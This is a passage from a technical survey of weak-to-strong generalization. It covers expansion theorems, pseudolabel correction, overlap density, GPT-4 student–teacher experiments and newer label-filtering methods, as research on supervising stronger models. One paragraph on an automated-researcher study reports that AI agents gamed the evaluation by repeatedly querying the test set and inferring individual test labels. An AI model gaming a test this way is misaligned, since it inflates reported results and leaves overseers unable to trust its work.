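**The mistakes form an isolated group.** Suppose the sarcastic reviews in the collection described earlier are neighbours only of one another. Their neighbourhood is then no larger than the group itself, so the group's expansion factor is 1. A student that copies the teacher's literal readings is just as consistent as one that understands sarcasm, so rewarding consistency does not correct the mistakes.

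Yarowsky's method faced a mild form of isolation, because about half of the occurrences he studied were the only use of the word in their document. For these, the program couldn't use another occurrence to correct a mistake, so it had to rely on the surrounding words. When a document used the word several times, the program could use the shared meaning to link an occurrence near "life" to one near "cell", and so pick up a clue it would otherwise have missed.

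**Neighbours belong to different classes.** Suppose the allowed alterations of a handwritten digit include turning it upside down, so that sixes and nines become neighbours. Even a perfect classifier is then inconsistent on about 20% of digits, which adds 48 points to its L at c = 6. A student that labels every nine a six has none of this inconsistency. If the teacher's labels are all correct, the student disagrees with them on 10% of digits, which adds only 14 points. Minimising L would therefore favour this student over a perfect one.

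Larger neighbourhoods strengthen expansion but weaken separation, because they make examples from different classes more likely to be neighbours. Choosing the alterations that define a neighbourhood requires some knowledge of the task. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels does not change which object it shows, but deleting one word from a sentence can reverse its meaning.

Balcan and colleagues estimated how co-training behaves when a small share of links cross between classes. At first, the confident set grows quickly and wrong labels build up slowly. Once this set covers most of the correct class, the correct labels can spread little further, while the wrong ones keep multiplying in the other class. Accuracy can then fall rapidly, so repeated rounds are riskier than a single one.

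**The student is inconsistent.** A flexible network can reproduce the teacher's labels, mistakes included, if training doesn't reward it for labelling similar inputs the same way. Xie and colleagues tested this in a smaller experiment by removing the distortions and other noise from the student's training on pseudolabelled photographs. The teacher scored 84.0%. A student of the same size scored 85.1% with all the noise, 84.6% without the distortions and 84.3% with no noise. When they used only 1.3 million unlabelled photographs, the student without noise scored 83.2%, slightly below its teacher's 83.3%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the small gain without noise in the first experiment came from randomness in the training procedure.

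Wei and colleagues added consistency in stages in a harder setting, where the teacher had learned from one kind of image and labeled another. They enforced consistency by finding the small change to each image that would most alter the student's prediction, then training the student to keep its prediction the same despite that change. The full method also applied this to changes inside the network and let the student ignore some of the worst-fitting pseudolabels. The table shows percentage accuracy on the new kind of image.

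| Teacher's images → new images | Teacher | Pseudolabels only | With consistency | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits → house numbers | 35.8 | 38.3 | 41.7 | 46.8 |
| Handwritten digits → digits on coloured backgrounds | 57.3 | 60.7 | 79.8 | 93.8 |
| House numbers → handwritten digits | 85.4 | 92.3 | 97.6 | 98.9 |
| Synthetic digits → house numbers | 86.3 | 90.6 | 93.4 | 94.8 |
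| Synthetic traffic signs → real ones | 77.8 | 85.7 | 90.5 | 95.4 |
| Photographs (STL-10) → photographs (CIFAR-10) | 58.7 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 67.0 |

Consistency helped in every case, though by only 0.3 points on the photographs. Students trained on pseudolabels alone also outperformed their teachers, possibly because networks tend to treat similar images alike even when training doesn't reward this. In three of the six cases, the teacher was wrong more than a third of the time, so the theorem did not apply, but the students still improved. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient for an improvement but evidently not necessary. Most of the figures come from single training runs, and each is the best accuracy reached during training, so small differences mean little.

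### Learning the classes without any labels

Wei and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem that uses no labels. The classifier sorts inputs into a known number of groups and is chosen to be as consistent as possible. Each group must receive a reasonable share of the inputs, since otherwise the classifier could be perfectly consistent by putting everything into one group. Without labels, there is no way to determine which group corresponds to which class, so the theorem counts errors under the matching that gives the fewest.

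Here c only has to be above 1, but the expansion must hold for all sets up to half the size of a class. The classifier's error is then at most c/(c−1) · μ or 2μ, whichever is larger. If c = 1.5, μ = 0.5% and every class makes up more than 2% of the inputs, the error is at most 1.5%.

A smaller c is enough because there are no wrong labels to fit. The classifier can only go wrong by drawing a boundary in the wrong place, and a boundary through the middle of a class always makes it inconsistent on many inputs. Suppose it puts 30% of a class into one group and 70% into another. With c = 1.5, the neighbourhood of the smaller part covers at least 45% of the class, so it extends into the larger part. Counting the inputs along the border shows that the classifier must be inconsistent on at least 10% of the class, whereas the true boundary makes it inconsistent on at most a fraction μ of inputs.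 Expansion has to hold for sets of up to half of a class because the smaller part of a divided class can be that large.

With pseudolabels, by contrast, a student lowers its training loss each time it reproduces a wrong label, and c has to be large enough to outweigh that gain in the worst case. But expansion has to hold only for sets as large as the teacher's mistakes in a class, which may be far less than half of the class. Wei and colleagues note that if the stronger form of expansion holds, a sufficiently consistent student gets a similar guarantee after training on pseudolabels. Its error then depends on how well the classes are separated and very little on how often the teacher was wrong, because the labels are needed only to match each group to its class.

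## Weaker assumptions, and how expansion was measured on text

Wei and colleagues count a student as inconsistent on an input if even one allowed variation changes its answer. Consistency training can bring an image classifier close to that standard when the variations are small shifts or changes of colour. The standard is harder to meet for text, because a 200-word review has an enormous number of paraphrases and the student fails if a single odd one flips its answer. If most reviews have such a paraphrase, the inconsistency term makes the bound useless. But Lang and colleagues point out that students often outperform their teachers without any special training against such cases, so the requirement is probably stricter than necessary.

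### Expansion within smaller groups

In *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021) keep the strict standard of consistency but assume less about the data and the teacher. They divide each class into *subpopulations*, such as poodles and labradors within the class of dogs, and require expansion only inside each one. The teacher labels inputs from a source, and the student has to do well on a target where the inputs differ. Each subpopulation has a source part and a target part, and neighbours must connect the two. The teacher's most common label in each source part must be the right class, ahead of every other class by at least a margin γ, but the teacher may be wrong on every target input.

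The student is the one that agrees best with the teacher on the source, out of all those whose inconsistency is at most μ. Suppose every set of up to half a subpopulation expands by a factor c above 1, and no subpopulation is more than r times as common in the target as in the source. The student's error on the target is then at most

max( (c+1)/(c−1), 3 ) · 8rμ/γ

The teacher's error rate matters only through γ. A student this consistent must give nearly all of a subpopulation the same label, and the teacher's labels only determine which one. But the constants make the limit large unless μ is very small. With c = 3, r = 1 and γ = 0.5, the limit is 4.8% if μ is 0.1%, and 48% if μ is 1%. The margin requirement also excludes the sarcasm collection, because the teacher mislabels a whole subpopulation of the source there.

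Cai and colleagues tested consistency training on photographs, with different subclasses of the same broad classes in the source and target. All their networks started from the same pretrained image features. A network trained only on the labelled source scored 56.7% on the target. Consistency training raised target accuracy to 72.6% but lowered source accuracy from 91.9% to 90.9%. The better of two methods designed to make source and target look alike reached 64.0% on the target.

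### Correcting labels and filling gaps

Lang and colleagues allow for a teacher that leaves some inputs unlabelled. Their keyword rule, for example, has nothing to go on when a review contains neither "incredible" nor "horrible". They therefore separate two effects:

- *Pseudolabel correction*: the student is more accurate than the teacher on the inputs that the teacher labelled.
- *Coverage expansion*: the student does well on inputs that the teacher did not label, although training never included them.

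*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) uses the same two effects to explain how a student improves on noisy or partial labels. Both effects can matter for self-revised data, because a developer who discards doubtful revisions leaves those prompts without labels.

Wei and colleagues' theorem can handle unlabelled inputs only by counting them as mistakes. For the theorem to apply, the teacher would then have to label at least two thirds of the inputs, but the keyword rule labels only 6% of film reviews.

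Lang and colleagues define expansion between two sets, A and B. For given numbers c and q, every group U that makes up more than a share q of B must satisfy

P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B)

The left side is the share of A that has a neighbour in U. With c = 0.8, any half of B must have neighbours that make up more than 40% of A. This c cannot exceed 1, because the neighbours of B can make up at most all of A. Its values are therefore not comparable with the factors above 3 that Wei and colleagues need.

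For pseudolabel correction, B contains the correctly labelled inputs of a class and A the wrongly labelled ones. The proof uses expansion only for the correctly labelled inputs on which the trained student is both right and consistent. Nobody knows before training which inputs those will be, so the condition has to cover every group that a student of the chosen type could produce, but no others. One could always collect the reviews with the fewest neighbours into a group that expands badly, but this does no harm if no such student could produce that group.

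Expansion therefore depends on the data, the neighbourhoods and the student together. A linear classifier on good features can produce far fewer groups than a large network that can memorise individual reviews. The student that only counts words fails for another reason. It is not consistent, because a paraphrase that replaces "incredible" with "horrible" flips its answer.

### Students that are consistent with most neighbours

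Lang and colleagues relax the strict standard by calling a student *η-robust* on an input if it gives a different label to at most a share η of the input's neighbours, with more common neighbours counting for more. Setting η to 0 recovers the strict standard. A student that is consistent on average is also η-robust on most inputs. For example, if it gives a different label to 1% of neighbours on average and η is 10%, it can fail to be η-robust on at most 10% of inputs (1% divided by 10%).

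In exchange, the data must satisfy a stronger condition. A student that may break a tenth of the links between neighbours could break exactly the links that the argument depends on. Suppose a group of inputs has 1,000 equally important links to mislabelled inputs, of which 900 lead to the same five inputs and the other 100 lead to 100 different ones. The group has 105 neighbours, but a student that ignored the 100 single links would leave it with only five. *Robust expansion* uses this worst case. It takes the smallest set of neighbours that still accounts for a share 1−η of the group's links, and requires that set to cover more than c times the group's share. With this change, the theorems hold for students that are only consistent on average.

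The definition counts all of a group's links, including those to inputs outside A. If at most a share η of these links lead to mislabelled inputs, the student can break all the links to mislabelled inputs, and the robust expansion is zero. So when the teacher's mistakes are rare among the neighbours, η has to be very small, which brings the requirement closer to the strict one.

### The bound for labelled inputs

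The result for pseudolabel correction applies to one class at a time, and only to inputs that the teacher labelled:

student's error ≤ 2α/(1−2α) · I + D + α · (1 − 3c/2)

- α is the teacher's error rate, which must be below one half.
- D is the share of inputs on which the student disagrees with the teacher.
- I is the share on which the student is not η-robust.
- c is the expansion from correctly labelled inputs to wrongly labelled ones.

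The theorem also requires that q be below ¾(1−2α) and that the student disagree with the teacher or be inconsistent on at most a fraction (1−α+3cα)/4 of the inputs.

Without assuming expansion, the student's error is at most D + α, since the student can be wrong only where it disagrees with the teacher or where the teacher is wrong. Expansion subtracts 3cα/2 from this bound, and inconsistency adds the term with I. The theorem therefore improves on D + α when I is below ¾c(1−2α). It guarantees that the student outperforms its teacher only if D and the inconsistency term total less than 3cα/2.

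Suppose c is 0.8 and the teacher labelled 1,000 inputs of a class, 200 of them wrongly. A perfectly consistent student disagrees with 180 of the labels. Adding the teacher's error rate (20%) to the disagreement rate (18%) shows that the student's error is at most 38%, while the theorem lowers this limit to 14%. If the student were inconsistent on 5% of the inputs, the theorem's limit would rise by 3.3 percentage points.

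The reason is easiest to see by counting. If the student gets all 800 correctly labelled inputs right, their neighbours include at least 160 of the 200 mislabelled inputs. Being consistent, the student gets those 160 right too. If it gets m of the 800 wrong, it still has to correct at least 160 − 0.2m mislabelled inputs. Both its new mistakes and its corrections are disagreements with the teacher, so

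m + 160 − 0.2m ≤ 180, which means m ≤ 25

With 25 new mistakes, the student corrects 155 of the teacher's errors and keeps 45, so it is wrong on 70 inputs, or 7%. The paper also includes a tighter version of the theorem, which gives exactly this figure. The formula above is a simplification of that version.

Wei and colleagues argue in the opposite direction, starting from the mistakes a student keeps. The loss in their theorem depends on the expansion factor, which must be known in advance. Lang and colleagues' bound applies to any student that meets the conditions, however it was trained, and tightens steadily as c rises.

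### The bound for unlabelled inputs

The theorem on coverage expansion requires two kinds of links between the unlabelled and labelled inputs of a class. Any sizeable group of unlabelled inputs must have enough correctly labelled neighbours if a student might consistently get the group wrong, and enough wrongly labelled neighbours if a student might consistently get it right. Under these conditions, a student that fits the teacher's labels well and is consistent on most of the unlabelled inputs has low error on those inputs.

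Requiring neighbours with wrong labels makes the limit tighter. A consistent student that is right about an unlabelled review will also be right about that review's mislabelled neighbours, and so will disagree with the teacher there. Because a certain number of the student's disagreements must be correct in this way, fewer can be due to mistakes. Lang and colleagues also prove a looser limit that needs only the correctly labelled neighbours.

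In the best case, with c = 1, q = 0 and a perfectly consistent student, the limit is (D − α)/(1 − 2α). Blum and Mitchell's co-training, with two views that are independent within each class, is one example. The same formula converts disagreement with randomly flipped labels into true error, so with ideal neighbours a teacher's fixed mistakes are no more harmful than random ones.

### Measuring expansion on film reviews

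Lang and colleagues tested their theory on the IMDb collection, which has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, half of them positive. The teacher is the keyword rule, which labels each review by whichever of its two words occurs more often. The student is a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that places texts with similar meanings close together. A review's neighbours are its paraphrases.

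To estimate expansion, the researchers needed to find each review a neighbour with the opposite kind of label (correct if the review's label was wrong, and wrong if it was correct). For example, the rule labels a negative review positive when it calls watching the film "an incredible burden". A paraphrasing model rewrites the review without either keyword ("a burden"), and GPT-4 then adds the other keyword ("a horrible burden"). The new version has the same meaning, but the rule correctly labels it negative. A classifier trained on correct labels rejected any paraphrase whose sentiment seemed to have changed.

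They trained the student five times, each time on a random 80% of the labelled reviews. For each student, they took the group of correctly labelled reviews that it got right and calculated the share of mislabelled reviews whose paraphrase was in that group. They divided this by the group's share of all correctly labelled reviews to estimate c, and kept the lowest of the five estimates. The table gives their results for reviews that the teacher labelled, with the highest disagreement and error over the five runs. The limits come from the tighter version of the theorem.

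| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error | 11% | 33% |
| Student's disagreement with the teacher | 12% | 29% |
| Estimated expansion, c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Limit on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |

For negative reviews, the theory predicted that the student would improve on its teacher, and it did. For positive reviews, expansion was lower, the limit was above the teacher's error, and the student did slightly worse than its teacher. The student's results on positive reviews are slightly better when averaged over the five runs, with an error of 30.9%, about 2 points below the teacher's, and a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The paper gives an average error of 4.5% on negative reviews, which is not fully consistent with a worst case of 4%, but both figures are far below 11%.

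The student also learned to classify reviews that the teacher had not labelled. Its highest error was 16% on the negative ones (the limit was 37%) and 29% on the positive ones (the limit was 33%). Its average accuracy over the whole test set was 81.8%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of classifier trained on correct labels. The word-counting student copied the teacher's labels exactly, called every other review negative, and scored 50.1%.

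Wei and colleagues assume that correctly labelled neighbours outnumber each sizeable group of mistakes. For the same data, this means that c, the expansion from wrongly to correctly labelled reviews, must exceed α/(1−α), which is 0.12 for the negative reviews and 0.49 for the positive ones. Lang and colleagues measured 0.17 and 0.32, so the condition failed for the positive reviews. A different choice of neighbours might have given a different result.

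### How far to trust the measurement

Finding the exact value of c means finding the group that expands least. When every possible group counts, checking expansion is coNP-complete, so no known method can do it in reasonable time for large collections. Restricting the check to groups that a student could produce makes it possible to estimate expansion from a sample. Lang and colleagues prove that, for a simple enough type of student, expansion in a large sample is close to expansion in the population. Finding the group that expands least within the sample is still intractable, so they used the one that expanded least out of five.

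This shortcut tends to overestimate c, since a sixth student might have produced a group that expands less. Using only one paraphrase per review tends to underestimate it, because a review may have neighbours in the group that the paraphraser did not write. Nobody knows which error is larger. The samples were also small. The negative reviews that the teacher labelled made up about 4% of the whole test set, and the positive ones about 2%. Of these, the teacher mislabelled roughly 110 negative reviews and 165 positive ones.

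The researchers measured ordinary expansion, not robust expansion, and left the inconsistency term out of the limits in the table. The limits would be higher if the students changed their answers on many paraphrases. The separation was partly a result of the setup, because the classifier discarded paraphrases that seemed to change the sentiment. The experiment is good evidence that paraphrases can link a teacher's mistakes to its correct labels, but it tests whether expansion predicts improvement in only two cases, one for each class.

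### Data in which easy and hard patterns overlap

The inputs a teacher gets wrong often lack the clue it relies on. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, build on this to describe which data should help a student most. They suppose that an input can contain an easy pattern, which both models can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. *Overlap density* is the share of inputs that contain both patterns.

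Suppose a teacher recognises only the word "horrible", while the student can also understand a complaint about a muddled plot. The teacher correctly labels reviews that contain both because of the word, and the student can learn from them that complaints about the plot are negative. It can then classify reviews that contain only the complaint, where the teacher's labels are little better than guesses. Without the overlapping reviews, the student would have to learn what plot complaints mean from those unreliable labels.

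Shin and colleagues adapt the pseudolabel correction theorem to this setting. Expansion must now link the correctly labelled overlapping inputs to the mislabelled inputs that contain only the hard pattern. A high overlap density alone does not guarantee this, because the student must also treat the two groups as neighbours and answer consistently across them.

Real data are not marked with easy and hard patterns, so the researchers estimated which patterns each input contains. They assumed that inputs on which the teacher has low confidence contain only the hard pattern. They classified the remaining inputs whose features most resembled a low-confidence input as overlapping. They trained students on mixtures with between 0% and 100% overlapping inputs, using 19 language datasets. The teacher was Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a linear classifier on the features of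 Llama 3 with 8 billion.

Accuracy generally rose with the share of overlapping inputs, but results varied between datasets. In some, the student did worse than its teacher because there were too few overlapping inputs or the method identified them badly. In others, it matched or slightly outperformed its teacher, and in the most favourable ones it came close to a student trained on correct labels. In a simulation where the researchers controlled the patterns, most of the improvement was on inputs with only the hard pattern, as the explanation predicts.

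Some of the gain on real data may come from more accurate labels rather than from overlap. The non-overlapping inputs include those on which the teacher was least confident, where its labels are probably least accurate, so replacing them with overlapping inputs improves the labels as well as the overlap. Training set size also varied, because a dataset with few overlapping inputs yields only a small training set when the mixture consists mostly of such inputs.

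Shin and colleagues also used their estimate to choose between sources of unlabelled data. They split datasets into two sources, one with 90% overlapping inputs and one with 10%. An algorithm then sampled from both, increasingly favouring the one that seemed to have more overlap. On some datasets, including Amazon product reviews, this produced better students than sampling at random. They did not expect it to work on every dataset, because some may contain hardly any overlapping inputs.

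## Experiments in which strong language models outperform weak teachers

Shin and colleagues used a large language model only as a source of features for a linear classifier. Fine-tuning the whole model gives the student much more freedom to copy its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, ran the founding experiment of this kind, and later researchers have mostly kept its three steps:

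1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on half of a dataset, using correct labels. This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher label the other half, and fine-tune a larger pretrained model on those labels. This model is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the *ceiling*, an estimate of how well the student could have done.

They express the result as the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

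PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. The PGR does not show how large the gap between teacher and ceiling is. With the same teacher and a ceiling of 62%, a student that scored 61% would also have a PGR of 0.5.

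### GPT-4 and its weaker relatives

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 language datasets, covering subjects such as science, ethics and sentiment, which they turned into two-way choices. They also used chess puzzles, where the model must find the best move, and *reward modelling*, where it must predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

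Students outperformed their teachers in nearly every combination of task and model size, but by very different amounts. On the language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers and more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. Some chess students with much weaker teachers did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. In reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This result is discouraging for critique-and-revise, because reward modelling is the only one of these tasks that involves judging whole written answers.

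Two changes helped on particular tasks. On chess, the researchers trained a chain of models, each slightly larger than the one that taught it. This worked better than having the smallest model teach the largest directly. The chain helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. On that last task, first fine-tuning the student on the text of the replies, without the human preference labels, raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

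### The confidence loss

The largest improvement came from a loss that lets the student disagree with its teacher. Ordinary training pulls the student towards the teacher's label. The *confidence loss* pulls it towards a mixture of that label and the student's own current answer:

target = (1−α) · (teacher's probability) + α · (student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1)

Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 80%. Ordinary training would pull the student down towards 30%. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident. The same mechanism also reinforces the student's own mistakes, so it matters that α starts at zero and reaches its full value only after a fifth of the training, by which time the teacher's labels have shaped the student's answers.

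The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to teach Llama 3 with 8 billion. The student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of them, which could be due to chance.

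The method would be hard to apply to written answers. To keep the student from predicting "yes" for every example, Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes". They note that such balancing is practical only when there are few possible labels.

### How far students imitate their teachers

With unlimited data, ordinary training on the teacher's labels should produce a perfect copy of the teacher and a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues looked for signs of this in their students. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, accuracy in reward modelling often rose at first and then fell well before the end of a single pass over the data. Stopping each run at its most accurate point would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. These gains show how much the later training hurt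 the students, but stopping at that point isn't a usable remedy because finding it requires correct labels.

Students also agreed with their teachers on more test inputs than the teachers got right, so they must have copied some of the mistakes. If a teacher is right on 70% of inputs and a student agrees with it on 80%, they make the same mistake on at least 10%.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. The researchers suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. The confidence loss reduced copying further. In the few settings where it worked best, students' predictions matched the correct answers more often than they matched their training labels.

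Several standard remedies for noisy labels did not reliably help in preliminary tests. A noise-tolerant loss brought no improvement over cross-entropy. Keeping only the teacher's most confident labels helped when about 60% of all the labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were. Drawing on expansion theory, the researchers also had the student rephrase each input and trained it to give the same answer to both versions, but this brought no improvement on the language tasks they chose. They did not tune these methods carefully, so the failures are weak evidence against them.

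### Errors that are easy or hard to imitate

Label-noise theory predicts that students will correct their teachers' random errors and copy the systematic ones. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers trained on a language model's features for science questions. Each teacher used only some of the features, while the student could use all of them, so it could imitate any teacher exactly by ignoring the features that teacher lacked. The student did imitate its teachers, and was hardly more accurate than they were.

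The researchers then randomly flipped correct labels until the set was exactly as inaccurate as the teachers' labels. Students trained on these labels were far more accurate than the labels. In a third version, the researchers added random flips to the labels of a teacher that used 300 features. The student was almost exactly as accurate as that teacher had been before the flips, so it removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

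They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned whole models, keeping the number of wrong labels fixed and changing only which inputs had them. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. With a weak model's real errors, students often improved for a while and then began to learn the errors. Students began to learn the errors much sooner when the wrong labels were on the longest inputs, which is an easy pattern to learn.

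In the most extreme test, the researchers added the teacher's answer to every prompt, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so the student could imitate the teacher just by repeating what it read. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. Apparently, a student can have the knowledge to correct its teacher and still not use it if copying is easier.

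### Whether the experiments flatter the student

Burns and colleagues ran these experiments to model people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic about that case. One is that a strong model may find human errors much easier to imitate than a small model's errors, because its pretraining on human writing gave it a lot of practice at predicting what people say.

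They call the other problem *pretraining leakage*. GPT-4's training text probably includes questions much like those in the tests, along with people's answers. Fine-tuning on weak labels may then only bring out answers the student has already seen. To test whether improvement depends on leakage, they used AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy on ImageNet, to teach a linear classifier on the features of DINO, a model pretrained on photographs without labels. The student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. A student can therefore outperform its teacher without leakage, though leakage may still account for part of the gains on text.

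Language models do seem to need some kind of pretraining to outperform a weak teacher. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 471 saved copies of two models with about 7 billion parameters, from different points in pretraining. They trained each copy to judge which replies were more helpful or more harmless, using labels from a teacher with a billion parameters. The earliest copies, including roughly the first 15 of one model, failed to outperform the teacher. Later copies did, and accuracy then levelled off with further pretraining.

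Yao and colleagues also found that students did better when a linear classifier could more easily predict the right answer from the pretrained model's features. The students were themselves linear classifiers on fixed features, so a close connection between the two is unsurprising.

### AI agents search for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the task was again to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

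The 0.97 figure overstates how well the method would do on new data, because the agents could check their predictions against the test set as often as they liked. Some agents trained many students with different random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. Others worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up.

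Tests on other tasks are better evidence. The researchers applied the agents' two best methods to these tasks, adjusting only their settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking computer programs. The human-tuned methods reached about half that PGR on programs. The agents' other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on programs. It relied heavily on the answers the student gave before training, which were much less accurate for programs than for mathematics.

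Two of the methods illustrate how the agents used the student's own knowledge. *EM posterior*, with a PGR of 0.78, rewrites the teacher's labels before training. The untrained student compares each pair of replies several times, varying the wording of the question and the order of the replies. The method also estimates how reliable the teacher is on each pair, using clues such as the teacher's confidence and whether the student agrees. It then combines the student's comparisons with this estimate using Bayes' rule.

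For example, suppose the student gives reply A a 20% chance of being better, but the teacher chooses A. If the teacher chooses A 70% of the time when A really is better and 40% of the time when it is not, the new label gives A a probability of

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.30

so the label now favours B. After training on the new labels, the student has better opinions of its own, and the method uses them to correct the labels again. Unlike in Patrini and colleagues' loss correction, the estimated error rates vary from pair to pair.

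The other method, with a PGR of 0.93, relies on consistency. Without using labels, it searches the student's internal activations for a direction that gives opposite answers when the two replies swap places. This direction sorts the pairs into two groups but does not show which group is which, so the method chooses the assignment that agrees with most of the teacher's labels. The student then trains mainly on pairs where this direction and the teacher agree. Finally, the method tries small random changes to the student and favours those that make its answers more confident and less dependent on the order of the replies. Wei and colleagues' theorem on learning without labels uses consistency in a similar way.

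A third method kept only the half of examples whose labels best fit the student's features, for instance because similar examples had the same label. It reached a PGR of 0.75. EleutherAI had tried a related filter that dropped the 10% of examples whose labels conflicted most with those of similar examples, but this filter did worse than ordinary training.

Wen and colleagues also tried EM posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using preferences about helpfulness. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The untrained model's own preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect their way of asking for those preferences was too crude, because the model had to choose between "A" and "B" without reasoning first.

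### Choosing which labels to trust

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, leave the teacher's labels unchanged and select the ones most likely to be correct. They train a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations at the end of an answer whether that answer is correct. Training the network requires correct labels, but they can come from a different dataset with the same format. For general knowledge, for example, the network learned from one collection of multiple-choice questions and then selected labels on five others.

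The table shows percentage accuracy. "Unfiltered" students learned from the teacher's labels on randomly chosen inputs, and "filtered" students learned from the same number of trusted labels. The mathematics students trained with reinforcement learning, using the teacher's answers in place of the correct ones.

| Task | Teacher → student | Teacher | Student before training | Unfiltered | Filtered | Correct labels |
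|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2-1B → 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B → 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B → 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B → 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B → 14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

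PGR can be misleading when the student is already better than its teacher, as in the first row. The student trained on unfiltered labels has a PGR of 0.83, but nearly all of that comes from knowledge it had before training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure improvement from the untrained student's score. By that measure, unfiltered labels produced 12% of the improvement that correct labels would have produced, and filtered labels produced 96%.

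In the last row, the student did better with filtered labels than with correct ones, mostly because the filter chose different puzzles, which tended to be easier. When the researchers kept those puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the teacher's moves. About 95% of the teacher's moves on these puzzles matched the official solutions. Since the filter left few errors for the student to correct, much of the student's success comes from better labels.

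Other recent methods avoid training on a weak model's answers. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the weak model as a critic. The critic only has to suggest a direction for revision that does not mislead, and the strong model supplies the knowledge. *Allspark* (2026) describes several methods that teach the strong model how training changed the weak one. One of them rewards the strong model for answers that became more likely in the weak model after reinforcement learning. A mistake that the weak model was equally likely to make before and after its training earns no reward, so this method does not teach the strong model to copy it.

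### What the student knows that the teacher does not

In all the main results above, the student was larger than its teacher and had usually learned more in pretraining. Self-revision lacks this advantage, because the model that writes the revisions and the model that learns from them are the same or closely related.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports averages for 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The "weak" teachers, which had already learned the task from correct labels, scored 79.2%, while the students scored 75.1% before training. After learning from the teachers, the students scored 82.5%, compared with a ceiling of 86.3%. The students had learned more in pretraining, but the teachers had learned things from the correct labels that the students initially lacked.

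Students in that experiment gained more when their mistakes overlapped less with the teacher's. The correlation between overlap and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between student and teacher. When a model learns from its own revisions, its mistakes are likely to overlap heavily with those in the revisions.

In a few experiments, the teacher was as strong as the student. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained each model on its own answers to general-knowledge questions. Qwen3-0.6B rose from 52.6% to 59.2% with unfiltered answers and to 61.6% with filtered ones. OLMo2-1B rose from 43.1% to 49.0% and 50.5%, respectively. Only the filtered runs benefited from correct labels, which were used to build the filter. Part of the gain in the unfiltered runs may come from practice with the question format, which even wrong answers can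 provide.

EleutherAI used a different method to test a teacher and student of equal strength. After Llama 3 had outperformed its weak teacher, the researchers had it relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy of Llama 3 on the new labels. These labels were better than the originals, and the fresh copy could in principle have improved on them again. They did this twice and found no consistent improvement over the first student.

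## What gives a stronger student its advantage

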